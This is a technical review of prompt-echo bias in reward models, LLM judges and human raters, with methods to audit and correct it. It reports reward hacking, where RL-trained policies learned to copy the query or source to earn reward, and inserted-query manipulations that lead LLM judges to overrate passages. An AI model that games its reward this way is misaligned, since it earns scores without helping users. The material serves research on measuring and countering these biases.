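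Training produced what the researchers call a "smart copier", a model that mostly copied whole sentences from the source, but selectively. For example, it copied the first three words of 28% of Reddit posts, but only 0.2% of posts that opened with a greeting or filler such as "hi" or "so".

| Summarizer | Sentences copied whole, Reddit | Sentences copied whole, news | Accurate summaries, Reddit | Accurate summaries, news |
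|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human choices only | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Trained on written summaries, then on human choices | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

Labelers preferred the model that copied more, choosing its summaries over the other model's 80% of the time for Reddit and 74% for news.

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The researchers had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy but had said nothing about copying, so labelers would have rated copied sentences well. The accuracy figures support this. But accuracy didn't seem to explain why labelers also preferred the model's summaries to those written by people, 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. The researchers therefore suspected that some labelers were mainly checking whether sentences occurred in the source. They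 could do this quickly, much as a search rater can scan a page for query words.

### Closer supervision of labelers

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to fix this mismatch. They trained each labeler, answered questions in a shared chat room, gave regular feedback and dismissed the least accurate labelers. They also collected choices in large batches, instead of feeding new ones into training continuously as the earlier project had, which made quality easier to check. On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

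The measure of copying was the length of the longest sequence of word pairs that a summary shared with its source, allowing gaps, divided by the number of word pairs in the summary.

| Summarizer | Reddit, 1.3B | Reddit, 6.7B | News, 1.3B | News, 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 66.7% | 61.4% | 76.3% | 76.2% |
| Trained on written Reddit summaries | 49.0% | 48.9% | 59.5% | 56.9% |
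| Then trained on human choices | 53.3% | 46.0% | 64.8% | 51.2% |

Training on human choices increased copying in the smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter model and reduced it in the larger one. So preference training doesn't always increase copying, but better supervision may not be the main reason. The new policies were larger than the earlier model, and they started from models trained on written summaries, a starting point that had already cut copying sharply in the first project.

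Labelers' judgments of copied sentences are better evidence for the effect of supervision. In the first project, labelers preferred the opening sentences of a Reddit post to its author's own summary 97% of the time. In the second, simple copied extracts of Reddit posts did badly. This difference fits the suspicion that the first project's labelers relied on a shortcut.

The results on news articles suggest the opposite. The closely supervised labelers still preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary, so Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases of strong preference to find out why. In 13 of them, the written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. They concluded that the labelers had judged reasonably. Some of the preference for copied news in the first project was probably reasonable too.

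When both summaries came from the smaller model trained on written summaries, labelers also chose the one that copied more 58% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The researchers did so 62% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, but there is no sign that copying appealed only to careless readers. When both summaries came from the larger model trained on human choices, labelers chose the one that copied more only 53% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

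One test of the reward models comes closer to measuring echo. It compared a summary that gives only the post's title with one that gives the title twice. The title is part of the prompt, so doubling it repeats the prompt's wording again without adding information. Both models preferred the single title more often than not, the smaller one 85% of the time and the larger one only 58%.

These projects bear on chat responses only indirectly, because a repeated question, unlike a sentence copied from an article, tells the reader nothing. Both are safe to write, which gives models an incentive to produce them. The basil echo, for example, can't be marked wrong. But labelers who look for copied sentences are checking accuracy, however crudely, while finding the user's question in a response doesn't help anyone check the advice that follows.

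### Choosing responses by overlap alone

If overlap with the prompt were the whole reward, a policy could increase its reward by echoing. In the FLIP paper, Wang and colleagues tested part of this idea by using overlap to select responses, without training a policy on it. They took 300 instructions from each of four benchmarks, generated 16 responses to each instruction, and selected the response whose words had the highest F1 overlap with the instruction. For comparison, they also selected responses with FLIP. The table shows a reward score for the first two benchmarks and the percentage of correct responses for the other two.

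| Benchmark | One response | Best of 16 by overlap | Best of 16 by FLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, typical user requests | 2.96 | 3.15 | 3.80 |
| Human Interest, requests on 16 subjects | 29.99 | 24.71 | 31.51 |
| MATH, competition problems | 23.67% | 22.33% | 27.13% |
| IFEval, precise instructions | 54.00% | 52.33% | 62.50% |

Selection by overlap did worse than FLIP on all four. On Human Interest, the score fell at every step as N grew from 1 to 16. On IFEval, it rose to 58.67% with two responses and then gradually fell. FLIP gained almost as much with two responses, so the early rise may have come from a better second batch rather than from overlap being informative.

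Selecting by overlap would have left the scores roughly unchanged if overlap were unrelated to quality, so the steady fall on Human Interest means that responses with higher F1 were usually worse, at least according to the model that scored them. Echo may not be the reason, because F1 also favours short responses. A 100-word answer that contains five of the nine words in the basil question has an F1 of 0.09. Including all nine words raises this to 0.17, and so does cutting the answer to 50 words while keeping the same five. Since responses from one model probably differ more in length than in how much of the prompt they repeat, the selection may have mostly picked the shortest ones. Recall would have been a better test of repetition.

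The researchers also argue that training a policy on this score would directly teach it to echo, since a word-for-word copy of the instruction has a perfect F1 of 1. They are surely right, but developers are unlikely to use this score alone as a reward. It is harder to predict what happens when overlap makes up a small part of a reward that mostly measures something else.

### A query rewriter that copied the query

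Reinforcement learning has led models to repeat their input exactly in query rewriting, where a model rephrases a search query before a retriever uses it, in the hope of finding better documents. In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model according to how highly the retriever ranked the relevant documents, measured by nDCG over the top ten results. When they reproduced earlier methods of this kind, the trained models tended to settle on copying the user's query. The researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the developers intended.

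When training began, the model could raise its score simply by copying the query. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document, the original queries scored 0.663, while the 4-billion-parameter model's rewrites scored 0.637 before the researchers trained it. Better rewrites were possible, since GPT-4.1's scored 0.712, but a policy that copies doesn't produce them. The researchers add that many retrievers have been trained on these same benchmarks and are sensitive to phrasing, so even sensible rewording can lower the score sharply.

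The prompt also affected how often the model copied the query. Some earlier work had told the model to keep the query if it couldn't find a better one. With a prompt like that, the trained policy changed only 51% of queries. With a prompt that encouraged exploration, it changed 95%, and adding a penalty for exact copies raised this to nearly 100%. The retrieval reward was the same in the first two cases, so the instruction to keep a good query accounts for much of the copying.

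This is fairly good evidence that policies adopt copying when it is a safe way to earn reward. The score wasn't inflated, though, because the copied query did find the relevant documents. A chatbot that answered a question by copying it would fail the user completely, and most scorers would notice. A closer parallel to the copied query is a sentence restating the question at the start of a good answer, if leaving it out risks a slightly lower score.

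### Closeness in meaning as part of a reward

An older experiment built a reward out of simple parts to see which ones mattered. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, trained Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, with rewards they could write down in full. One of them was

$$\frac{\text{words}}{100} \times \frac{\text{different three-word sequences}}{\text{all three-word sequences}} \times \text{similarity to the query}.$$

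The first part favours length, and the second discourages repetition within the response. The third multiplies the embedding vectors of the query and the response and doesn't count shared words. At regular points during training, the researchers checked whether a much larger reward model, with 34 billion parameters, also gave the policy's responses higher scores.

| Reward used in training | Rank correlation, Anthropic-HH | Rank correlation, AlpacaFarm |
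|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 |
| Length without repetition | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Length without repetition, times similarity | 0.86 | 0.86 |

When the simple reward left out similarity, training on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with human preferences, raised that reward but had almost no consistent effect on the larger model's score. After similarity was added to the reward, the two mostly rose together. Each correlation rests on only about ten checkpoints, so the exact values are uncertain, but the improvement on Anthropic-HH is large. Training on similarity alone didn't raise the larger model's score.

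Rewarding similarity seems to have worked by keeping long responses on topic. GPT-4 judged 85.9% of sentences relevant before this training, 76.5% after training for length alone, 81.6% with the control on repetition added, and 84.8% with similarity rewarded as well. This last combination therefore prevented most of the drift but didn't make responses more relevant than they were before training.

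An echo by itself would earn little under this formula, because a 13-word response gets only 0.13 for length while a 200-word one gets 2. But a long answer that also restated the question might gain from the higher similarity. Kim and Seo didn't count restatements, so it is unknown whether their policy learned to add them. The risk is plausible because they computed similarity with the version of Contriever that Fayyaz and colleagues later found tended to score passages without the answer above passages that contained it.

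Researchers could test whether rewarding echo makes chat models echo by changing only that part of the reward. They would train two policies from the same starting point, with rewards that differed only in a small bonus for restating the prompt, and count restatements in the responses to new prompts. No published study appears to have done this. Researchers would first have to measure the reward model's existing preference for or against restatement to know how large the total bonus was.

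## How to test a judge for the overlap effect

An auditor can measure a judge's preference for restatement without knowing how the judge works. The auditor makes two versions of each response, one with a restatement of the prompt added and one with other text of equal length added, and compares their scores. This works for human raters, automatic metrics, LLM judges and reward models. Researchers have used each part of the procedure separately, but no published study appears to have applied all of it to chat answers.

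### Preparing the versions

The auditor starts with responses of known quality, such as answers to questions with checkable solutions or answers graded by several experts. The set should include good, mediocre and worthless answers. Restating the prompt can't raise a score that is already at the maximum, so a set of only excellent answers would hide the effect. The prompts should be clear and visible to the reader, so that restating them serves no purpose.

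Each response then gets several openings. In the table, every opening has seven words and comes before the same advice, "water it when the top inch of soil is dry".

| Version | Opening | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | |
| Restatement | "To stop your basil plant from wilting," | |
| Matched control | "As many people with gardens will know," | Length and position |
| Courteous control | "Thanks for your question, happy to help:" | Courtesy |
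| Reworded restatement | "When a potted herb begins to droop," | Mention of the topic |

The first three versions are enough to measure the overlap effect, and the last two help explain it. If the courteous control scores as well as the restatement, the judge may be rewarding politeness. If the reworded restatement scores as well, the judge is probably responding to the question's meaning rather than its exact words.

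Each response needs its own matched control because extra text doesn't always raise the score. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested an LLM-based scorer of short essay-like answers. Padding the answers with meaningless text made little difference, and duplicating long passages lowered the scores on average, although studies of older scoring systems had found otherwise. The effect of length can also depend on how good the text is. When Yu and colleagues had a language model expand passages without changing their meaning, LLM judges tended to raise the grades of passages they had rated low, but sometimes lowered the grades of highly relevant ones.

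Adding a fixed opening leaves the rest of the response unchanged, but the result may read awkwardly. A language model can add the restatement more smoothly, but it may also improve other sentences. Wang and colleagues limited this problem in their search for reward-model biases by rewriting both sides of each comparison, once to add the feature and once to leave it out. For their final tests, they used three rewriting models from different companies, since a bias that appears with all three is less likely to come from how one model rewrites text.

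It also helps to try several wordings of the restatement, because small differences between edits can change the score. On one set of political prompts, Wang and colleagues found that doubling words lowered the reward by 0.76 points, while adding extra spaces between words raised it by 0.91.

### Removing the prompt's words

A biased judge may also mark down a good answer that lacks the prompt's words. To test for this, the auditor needs two paraphrases of a good answer, one that replaces the words it shares with the prompt and one that replaces other words.

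| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | "Basil wilts when the soil dries out, so water the plant when the top inch is dry." |
| Prompt's words replaced | "Leaves droop when the soil dries out, so water the pot when the top inch is dry." |
| Other words replaced | "Basil wilts when the dirt dries up, so water the plant once the top inch is dry." |

Both paraphrases change three words and keep the length at 17. If the judge scores the first paraphrase lower than the second, the missing overlap is a likely reason.

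The auditor should check that the two paraphrases are equally clear, since an obscure substitute such as "orange cyprinids" could itself lower the grade. Some words, such as the name of a disease, have no fair substitute, and the auditor should leave out responses that depend on them.

### Scoring the versions blind

Human raters should not know which version they are scoring. A person who sees the same watering advice under two openings will probably guess the purpose of the test, so each rater should see only one version of any response. Assigning versions at random keeps a strict rater from scoring mostly restatements. An LLM judge should receive each version in a new conversation, and a reward model should receive each version in the input format it normally uses.

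If the judge compares two responses rather than scoring each one separately, an auditor should present each pair in both orders. If the restatement always came first, the auditor could easily mistake a preference for the first response for an overlap effect. Yu and colleagues gave four small models pairs of passages that human assessors had graded differently. Reversing the order changed the model's choice in 24% to 45% of pairs, depending on the model and the set of queries. In about three-quarters of those cases, the model gave its choice more than 95% probability in both orders.

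### A worked example

Suppose that an auditor tests 200 responses, each to a different prompt, and the judge scores them out of 10.

| Version | Average score | Change from original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.00 | |
| Matched control | 6.15 | +0.15 |
| Restatement | 6.40 | +0.40 |

An auditor without a control would report an overlap effect of 0.40, but 0.15 of that comes from adding any opening at all, so the actual overlap effect is 0.25.

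To find the uncertainty, the auditor subtracts the control's score from the restatement's score for each response. If the 200 differences have a standard deviation of 1.0, the standard error of their average and the 95% interval are

$$\frac{1.0}{\sqrt{200}} = 0.071, \qquad 0.25 \pm 1.96 \times 0.071 = 0.11 \text{ to } 0.39.$$

The judge therefore probably does favor the restatement, by somewhere between a tenth and four tenths of a point.

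Pairing makes the estimate much more precise. Suppose the auditor had instead added restatements to one group of 200 responses and controls to another 200, and scores within each group had a standard deviation of 2.0. The standard error would be 0.20, and the interval would run from −0.14 to 0.64, so the auditor couldn't distinguish the effect from differences in quality between the two groups.

A judge may still have the overlap effect if the interval includes zero. With only 50 responses, the paired test would give an interval from −0.03 to 0.53, which is compatible with both no effect and a large one. To estimate the effect to within about 0.07 points, the auditor would need 800 responses. Ten responses to the same prompt give less information than ten responses to different prompts, so the auditor should average the differences for each prompt before calculating the interval.

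Whether a 0.25-point bonus matters depends on how far apart the judge usually scores correct and incorrect answers. The bonus will rarely change which answer wins if the gap is four points, but it often will if the gap is half a point. The auditor can check this by adding the restatement only to the worse of two answers and counting how often that answer then scores higher than the better one. Reward models have no fixed scale, but under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 0.25-point bonus raises a response's chance of being preferred over an otherwise equal one from 50% to 56%.

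The test prompts should resemble those the judge will be used on. Wang and colleagues found that one reward model strongly preferred lists in answers to requests for how-to guides, but not across a broad mix of prompts. A judge might likewise reward restatement in answers to medical questions but not in responses to requests for code. But an auditor who checks 20 kinds of prompt at the usual 5% level should expect about one false alarm even if the judge is unbiased. Wang and colleagues therefore multiplied each p-value by the number of biases tested (a Bonferroni correction), then used new prompts to retest the biases that remained significant.

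### Why existing ratings are weaker evidence

It takes less work to fit a regression to existing ratings and estimate how scores change with overlap while holding measured quality constant. The hard part is measuring quality well enough.

Suppose that a perfect judge gives every response a score equal to its true quality. Quality and overlap each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The auditor fits

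$$\text{score} = a + b \times \text{overlap} + c \times \text{measured quality}.$$

This judge ignores overlap, so the coefficient $b$ should be zero, and it is zero if the measure of quality is exact. If random error accounts for half the variation in the measure, $b$ comes out at 0.29. This spurious effect appears because overlap helps to predict the part of quality that the measure missed. Leaving quality out of the regression gives a $b$ of 0.5.

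The regression can also hide a real effect. If the measure of quality comes from human raters who also overrate echo, holding their ratings constant removes some of the bias the auditor wants to find. Collecting more ratings doesn't fix either problem.

The echoes in already-rated responses occurred naturally, whereas an inserted opening can be unlike anything a chatbot would write. Existing ratings are therefore useful for choosing which kinds of prompt and restatement to test, but they can't replace the audit. Scoring the same response under a different prompt can't replace it either, because that changes the request as well as the overlap.

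### Finding echo in a single text

The audit gives an average for the judge. A developer may also want to know which responses contain an echo, and the simplest method is to search them for spans copied from the prompt. In the basil echo, an exact search finds only four consecutive words, but a search that treats "my" and "your" as the same word finds all six from "stop" to "wilting". Looser matching catches more echoes but also more accidental matches.

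Weighting words by rarity, as BM25 does, reduces accidental matches. *Identifying off-topic student essays without topic-specific training data* (Higgins, Burstein and Attali, 2006) used a similar weighting to compare essays with the essay question. Suppose that in a question, "basil" and "wilting" each weigh 9.2, while the more common "stop" and "plant" each weigh 2.3. A response that repeats "basil" and "wilting" then covers 80% of the question's weight, while one that repeats "stop" and "plant" covers 20%. Without weights, both would cover half. The drawback is that a good answer most needs to repeat the rare words.

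Another check is to delete the copied text, after which a person or an LLM judge can grade the remainder with the question in view. For example, without "To stop your basil plant from wilting", one response still has "water it when the top inch of soil is dry", while another has only "there are several things to consider".

It is best to examine the opening sentence separately, because a threshold for the whole response would miss most restatements in long answers.

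### Prompt copying in student essays

Automated essay scoring has dealt with copied prompts for two decades. Higgins and colleagues at the Educational Testing Service defined a copied-prompt essay as one that consists entirely or mainly of text from the essay question. Matching exact spans of text was too unreliable for detecting these essays, because some students retyped the question with misspellings, omissions or additions.

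Higgins and colleagues used five features instead: the essay's weighted similarity to the prompt, its length, the share of its content words that don't occur in the prompt, the variety of its vocabulary, and how often it addressed someone directly, with words such as "hello" or "thanks". The last feature was meant to catch students who wrote to the computer or the examiners instead of answering. They grouped these irrelevant essays with copied prompts as "bad-faith" essays and trained one classifier to detect both.

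No single similarity cutoff could separate ordinary essays from both copied prompts and irrelevant essays, because copied prompts closely resemble the question, irrelevant essays hardly resemble it, and ordinary essays fall in between. The table compares a flexible classifier that used only similarity with one that used all five features.

| Source of bad-faith essays | Good essays flagged, similarity only | Bad essays missed, similarity only | Good essays flagged, five features | Bad essays missed, five features |
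|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMAT (business school admission) | 13.2% | 14.4% | 0.94% | 12.7% |
| GRE (graduate school admission) | 8.6% | 18.0% | 0.90% | 30.0% |
| TOEFL (English as a foreign language) | 15.3% | 39.0% | 5.9% | 36.8% |

The extra features greatly reduced false alarms, though on the GRE the classifier also missed more bad essays at the chosen setting. These figures combine copied prompts with irrelevant essays, which were more common in practice, so the accuracy for copied prompts alone is unknown. The good essays came from school pupils and the bad ones from tests for university applicants, so the classifier may have learned some of the differences between the two groups of writers.

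State testing programs use simpler rules. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the scoring program gives an essay a zero if at least 80% of it exactly matches the reading passage, the prompt or the directions. This happened to 3.9% of 3.2 million essays, or roughly 126,000, with rates from 2.9% to 6.1% depending on the grade. Texas did not send these essays to human scorers, so nobody can tell from its routine comparisons with human scores how many of the zeros were mistakes. On Utah's state writing test, the program flagged responses with at least 70% copied text, and people then scored the flagged responses from the end-of-year test by hand, according to Jordan School District's *Changes to the SAGE Writing Assessment Scoring Engine 2017-2018*.

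Some copying is deliberate and harmless. In the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *Machine Scoring Questions and Answers* (2026), one question comes from a teacher who tells students to copy the prompt so that they answer every part of it. The department allows limited copying but says that at least 30% of a response must generally be the student's own writing.

### Classifiers trained on inserted queries

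A detector can also learn from examples. Tamber and Lin trained two classifiers to tell ordinary passages from altered ones, given the passage and the query. Some of the altered passages were random or scrambled text containing the query or its keywords. Others were relevant passages with an unrelated sentence added. The classifiers' training differed only in the source of those unrelated sentences, which was ordinary web passages for one and a collection of hateful statements for the other.

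The table gives results for five of the seven collections they tested. A miss means the classifier accepted a passage with an inserted query as normal.

| Collection | Missed, ordinary sentences | Missed, hateful sentences | Clean passages flagged, ordinary sentences | Clean passages flagged, hateful sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2019 (web search) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| NFCorpus (health) | 2.2% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
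| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.3% | 11.6% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| CLIMATE-FEVER (climate claims) | 0.5% | 10.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| FiQA (finance) | 0.6% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 12.6% |

The classifier trained with ordinary sentences missed no more than 2.2% of inserted queries in any collection. The other classifier missed more than 10% in two collections, although both had seen the same kinds of inserted query in training. Changing the training examples for one manipulation made the classifier worse at detecting another. Tamber and Lin suggest that this second classifier flagged so many clean passages in FiQA because people write informally there and sometimes use coarse language, which it may have mistaken for hateful text.

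When altered passages are rare, even a classifier with a low rate of false alarms can flag more clean passages than altered ones. If one FiQA passage in 1,000 contained an inserted query, the better classifier would almost certainly find it, but it would also flag about 32 clean passages, while the other classifier would flag about 126.

Low miss rates on this test also don't show that either classifier could detect a restated question in a chat answer. The queries were inserted into unrelated text, so a classifier could succeed by detecting the mismatch. That cue is missing when a restatement opens an answer on the same subject.

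### Deciding whether the overlap is unearned

A program can measure overlap from the prompt and the response alone. But someone has to judge whether the overlap makes the response better, which depends on the question and the reader.

Suppose someone asks, "Is it safe to water basil at night?" and the reply is "Yes, it is safe to water basil at night." Eight of the reply's nine words come from the question, but it answers the question completely. In the original basil echo, eight of the 13 words are new, but they don't help the person asking. A developer who applied Ohio's 30% rule would reject the useful reply and accept the echo.

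A classifier could learn to tell helpful echoes from useless ones only from correctly labeled examples, and raters who overrate matching words might label many useless echoes as helpful. A safer way to label an echo is to give some people the original text and others a version without the echo, then check whether the second group understands the answer as well and can act on it as quickly. This takes several people for every text, while a computer can count shared words in a fraction of a second. The audit needs no such labels, because the auditor adds the restatement and knows what the response contained without it.

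## How to neutralize the effect, and what it costs

Developers can try to reduce an overlap effect by changing the text given to the scorer, the judge's instructions, the reward model or the rewards in policy training. Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from passage retrieval or from work on other biases, such as a preference for long answers. No published study appears to have measured the overlap effect before and after applying any of them to chat answers that restate the question. Every remedy can also overcorrect, because some answers need to repeat the question's words.

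### Removing the echo before scoring

The most direct remedy is to score a copy of the response with the restated text removed, while the user still receives the original. A program can find spans copied from the prompt and replace them with a blank. The restatements then can't affect the score, so training a policy on the scores neither encourages nor discourages them.

| Question | Response | Text the scorer sees |
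|---|---|---|
| How do I stop my basil plant from wilting? | To stop your basil plant from wilting, water it when the top inch of soil is dry. | To […], water it when the top inch of soil is dry. |
| Is it safe to water basil at night? | Yes, it is safe to water basil at night. | Yes, it is […]. |
| Do I need part HX-4417 or HX-4471? | You need part HX-4417. | You […]. |

The first two answers survive, but the third loses the part number because both candidates already appear in the question. A more conservative program would remove only an opening clause that is followed by more text.

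Vo and colleagues tested a filter that uses a language model to clean each passage before the judge reads it. They started with PromptArmor, a tool for finding hidden instructions to a model. It mostly left inserted queries in place, because language models don't usually classify a search query as an attack. A version modified to look for queries removed nearly all those inserted directly, but some got through when a model had reworded them first.

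The table gives the share of passages that each judge overrated when the inserted text was in English. Vo and colleagues don't say which version of the filter produced these figures, but the size of the drop suggests the modified one.

| Judge | Clean passages | Query inserted, no filter | Query inserted, filter | Reworded query inserted, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22% | 27% | 21% | 23% |
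| Qwen3-32B | 26% | 38% | 29% | 32% |

The filter sometimes deleted or altered legitimate text when it detected no clear insertion. For direct queries in eight languages, GPT-OSS underrated 4% to 7% of passages with the filter, compared with 3% or 4% without it. Damage to the text may also explain why Qwen3 still overrated 28% to 30% of filtered passages in every language, a higher rate than for clean text.

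A small trained classifier would be cheaper to run than a language model, but the ones Tamber and Lin built were less accurate on some unfamiliar collections.

### Scoring a paraphrase

A developer could instead have a language model reword every response before scoring. This would break up exact matches with the prompt but probably wouldn't do much about echo, because a good paraphrase still restates the question. For example, "To stop your basil plant from wilting" might become "To keep your basil from drooping". The Vietnamese queries that misled Vo and colleagues' judges show that a restatement can raise a grade with almost no shared words.

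Paraphrasing can also change scores for unrelated reasons. Yu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite passages in four ways and kept only the versions that the same model judged to have the original meaning. Switching between active and passive voice made almost no difference to LLM judges' grades, but shortening a passage consistently lowered them. A paraphraser that shortens wordy answers could therefore lower their scores even if they don't echo the prompt. Removing the prompt's words may also lower scores, since the judges in the same study gave only a 1 to many answers that lacked those words.

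Paraphrasing is therefore more useful for auditing a judge than for correcting its scores.

### Changing what the judge has to do

A longer prompt for the judge takes little effort to try. In Alaofi and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 made fewer errors on random passages with inserted queries when the prompt told it to explain its grade or to imagine using the passage in a report.

The table shows each prompt's drawbacks on ordinary search passages. It gives approximate rates for GPT-4, calculated from the published precision figures and the share of passages the model labeled relevant.

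| Prompt | Relevant passages accepted | Non-relevant passages accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 90% | 35% |
| Explain the grade | 63% | 15% |
| Imagine a report | 91% | 40% |

Asking for an explanation made GPT-4 stricter overall. It more than halved the false acceptances, but GPT-4 then missed over a third of the relevant passages. The report prompt kept nearly all the relevant passages but accepted slightly more of the non-relevant ones than the basic prompt did, even though it had helped with random text.

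Neither prompt protected every model. By the same calculation, Command-R+ still accepted about 58% of non-relevant passages when it had to explain its grade, and GPT-4o's rate rose from about 15% to 20%. Most of the nine models also still made errors on the insertion tests in results averaged over all three prompts.

A developer can also merge the grades after the judge gives them, which removes any error between a 2 and a 3. Yu and colleagues found that merging four grades into two left fewer passages overrated than asking the models directly for a yes or no. However, the merged grades no longer distinguish a partial answer from a complete one.

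Asking the judge to quote the words that answer the question might work better than asking for general reasons. "To stop your basil plant from wilting, there are several things to consider" contains no answer, so a judge that followed the instruction would quote nothing. If it quoted the opening clause anyway, a program could detect that the words came from the prompt and send the response to a person. The person would still have to check whether the quotation was a real answer, since correct answers like "You need part HX-4417" can also repeat the prompt. Kutlu and colleagues required crowd workers to copy out supporting sentences, but they didn't test whether this reduced the effect of matching words, and there seems to be no such test for LLM judges either.

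For human raters, the corresponding remedy is to use domain experts, since Kinney and colleagues found that generalists relied more on keywords. Nobody has measured how much of the overlap effect remains among experts, and they are too expensive to grade everything. One compromise is to have them grade a few hundred answers, including some with useless restatements, and mix these into the work of other raters or LLM judges as a check. Alaofi and colleagues suggest similar checks for LLM judges, like the questions with known answers that employers already use to monitor human labelers.

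### Balanced training pairs

A reward model can learn to favor responses that restate the question if preferred responses do so more often than rejected ones. Developers can counter this by adding pairs in which the response that restates the question is worse. For example, one response might restate the basil question and then recommend keeping the soil soggy, while the other gives sound advice without restating the question. If the model can recognize sound advice, these pairs teach it that restatement doesn't make up for bad advice.

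Adding too many pairs in which the restating response loses turns the bonus for restatement into a penalty. In the earlier invented example, labelers chose the restating response in 58 of 100 pairs, and a model that couldn't detect accuracy gave restatement a bonus of 0.32 points. With 16 added pairs, the restating response wins 58 of 116 and the bonus falls to zero. With 100 instead, it wins 58 of 200 and the model learns a penalty of 0.90 points.

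A safer method is to train on ties. The developer makes two versions of one response, one with a useless restatement and one with a matched control, and labels them as equally good. Training on these pairs pushes the difference in reward toward zero whether it starts out positive or negative, so adding more of them can't turn a bonus for restatement into a penalty.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses ties in another way. It pairs two answers to one question with an unrelated question and labels them equally good, since neither addresses it. If the reward model had learned to score bullet points highly regardless of relevance, these ties would teach it to reward them only in a relevant answer. The method would need a change to work for echo, because an answer that restates the basil question doesn't echo a prompt about mortgages. The developer would have to add a restatement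 of the mortgage question to one of the two answers before labeling them a tie.

None of these designs has a published test on restated questions. The closest work is by Zhao and colleagues, who trained a judge to reject opening sentences, many of which restated the problem, but tested it on other empty responses. For length, *ODIN* (2024) reports that earlier changes to training data, including balancing, either made reward models less accurate or left a substantial correlation between length and reward.

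### Separating overlap from quality

*ODIN* leaves the training data as it is and gives the reward model two outputs, or heads. Both heads use the same internal representation of the prompt and response, but one produces a quality reward $r_Q$ and the other a length reward $r_L$. During training, their sum has to predict which response people chose:

$$L_R = -\log \sigma\big(r_Q(x,y_c) + r_L(x,y_c) - r_Q(x,y_r) - r_L(x,y_r)\big),$$

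where $y_c$ is the chosen response to prompt $x$ and $y_r$ the rejected one. Another term forces the length signal into the length head:

$$L_L = |\rho(r_Q, \text{length})| - \rho(r_L, \text{length}),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of training examples. This term is lowest when the quality reward has no correlation with length and the length reward has a perfect one. A further term, $L_O = |W_Q W_L^{T}|$, pushes the two heads' weights, $W_Q$ and $W_L$, to use different parts of the representation. The full objective is

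$$L_R + \lambda_L\big(L_L(y_c) + L_L(y_r)\big) + \lambda_O L_O,$$

and the researchers set both constants, $\lambda_L$ and $\lambda_O$, to 1. They also fixed the scale of the weights, since otherwise the model could satisfy the extra terms by shrinking the quality head's weights to zero. When they trained a policy, they discarded the length head and used only $r_Q$.

The method worked well for length on a 7-billion-parameter model of that period.

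| Measure | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of reward with length | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy, all test pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy when people chose the longer response | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when people chose the shorter response | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The 0.9-point loss in overall accuracy is small and partly expected, because people had chosen the longer response in 66% of the test pairs, which raises the accuracy of a model that favors length. Eight college students also preferred responses from policies trained with ODIN to responses of similar length from policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

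The researchers left other biases to future work. To adapt the method to overlap, a developer would replace length with a measure of how much a response repeats its prompt. Word recall would suit this better than precision, which falls as a response gets longer. But recall depends on the prompt, because a response can easily repeat all of a three-word query but rarely all of a 300-word one. The developer would need to collect several responses to each prompt and subtract the prompt's average overlap before calculating the correlation.

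The harder problem is that some overlap is useful. Suppose quality and overlap are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, and a perfect judge must be adjusted so that its scores don't correlate with overlap. The best it can do is score quality minus half of overlap, with both measured in standard deviations. It would then rank about one pair in six incorrectly. To avoid this, the developer could train the second head to detect restatements inserted at random into good and bad responses. Because these restatements don't correlate with quality, removing their influence should reduce accuracy only slightly.

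An extra head helps only if its input includes the response. In *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Shi and colleagues trained a head that takes only the prompt and predicts the average reward for responses to it. They subtracted this prediction from the reward to stop policies from drifting toward one format, such as academic papers, whatever the user requests. Every response to a given prompt loses the same amount, so a response that gained 0.25 points by restating the question would keep that full advantage.

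### Correcting a finished reward model

Retraining isn't always possible, so Fein and colleagues developed a correction for existing reward models. A reward model converts each prompt and response into a long list of numbers, $h$, and calculates the reward from it. To correct for length, the researchers averaged these lists over wordy correct answers and over concise correct answers. The difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1, gives a direction $p$ that represents wordiness. They then removed the part of $h$ that lies in this direction:

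$$h_{\text{corrected}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p,$$

where $\alpha = 1$ removes all of it. The table gives the results for five reward models.

| Bias | Result of the correction |
|---|---|
| Length | Gap between wordy and concise correct answers shrank |
| Against expressions of uncertainty | Shrank in all five models |
| Position of the correct answer | Shrank in three models |
| Agreement with the user | No way found to reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without other harm, such as less agreement with correct ones |
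| Similarity to particular models' writing | Classed as too complex for this method |

The successful corrections reduced general accuracy only slightly. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with all three corrections combined. The length correction also worked in best-of-64 selection on new math questions, where it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.076 to 0.007 and raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

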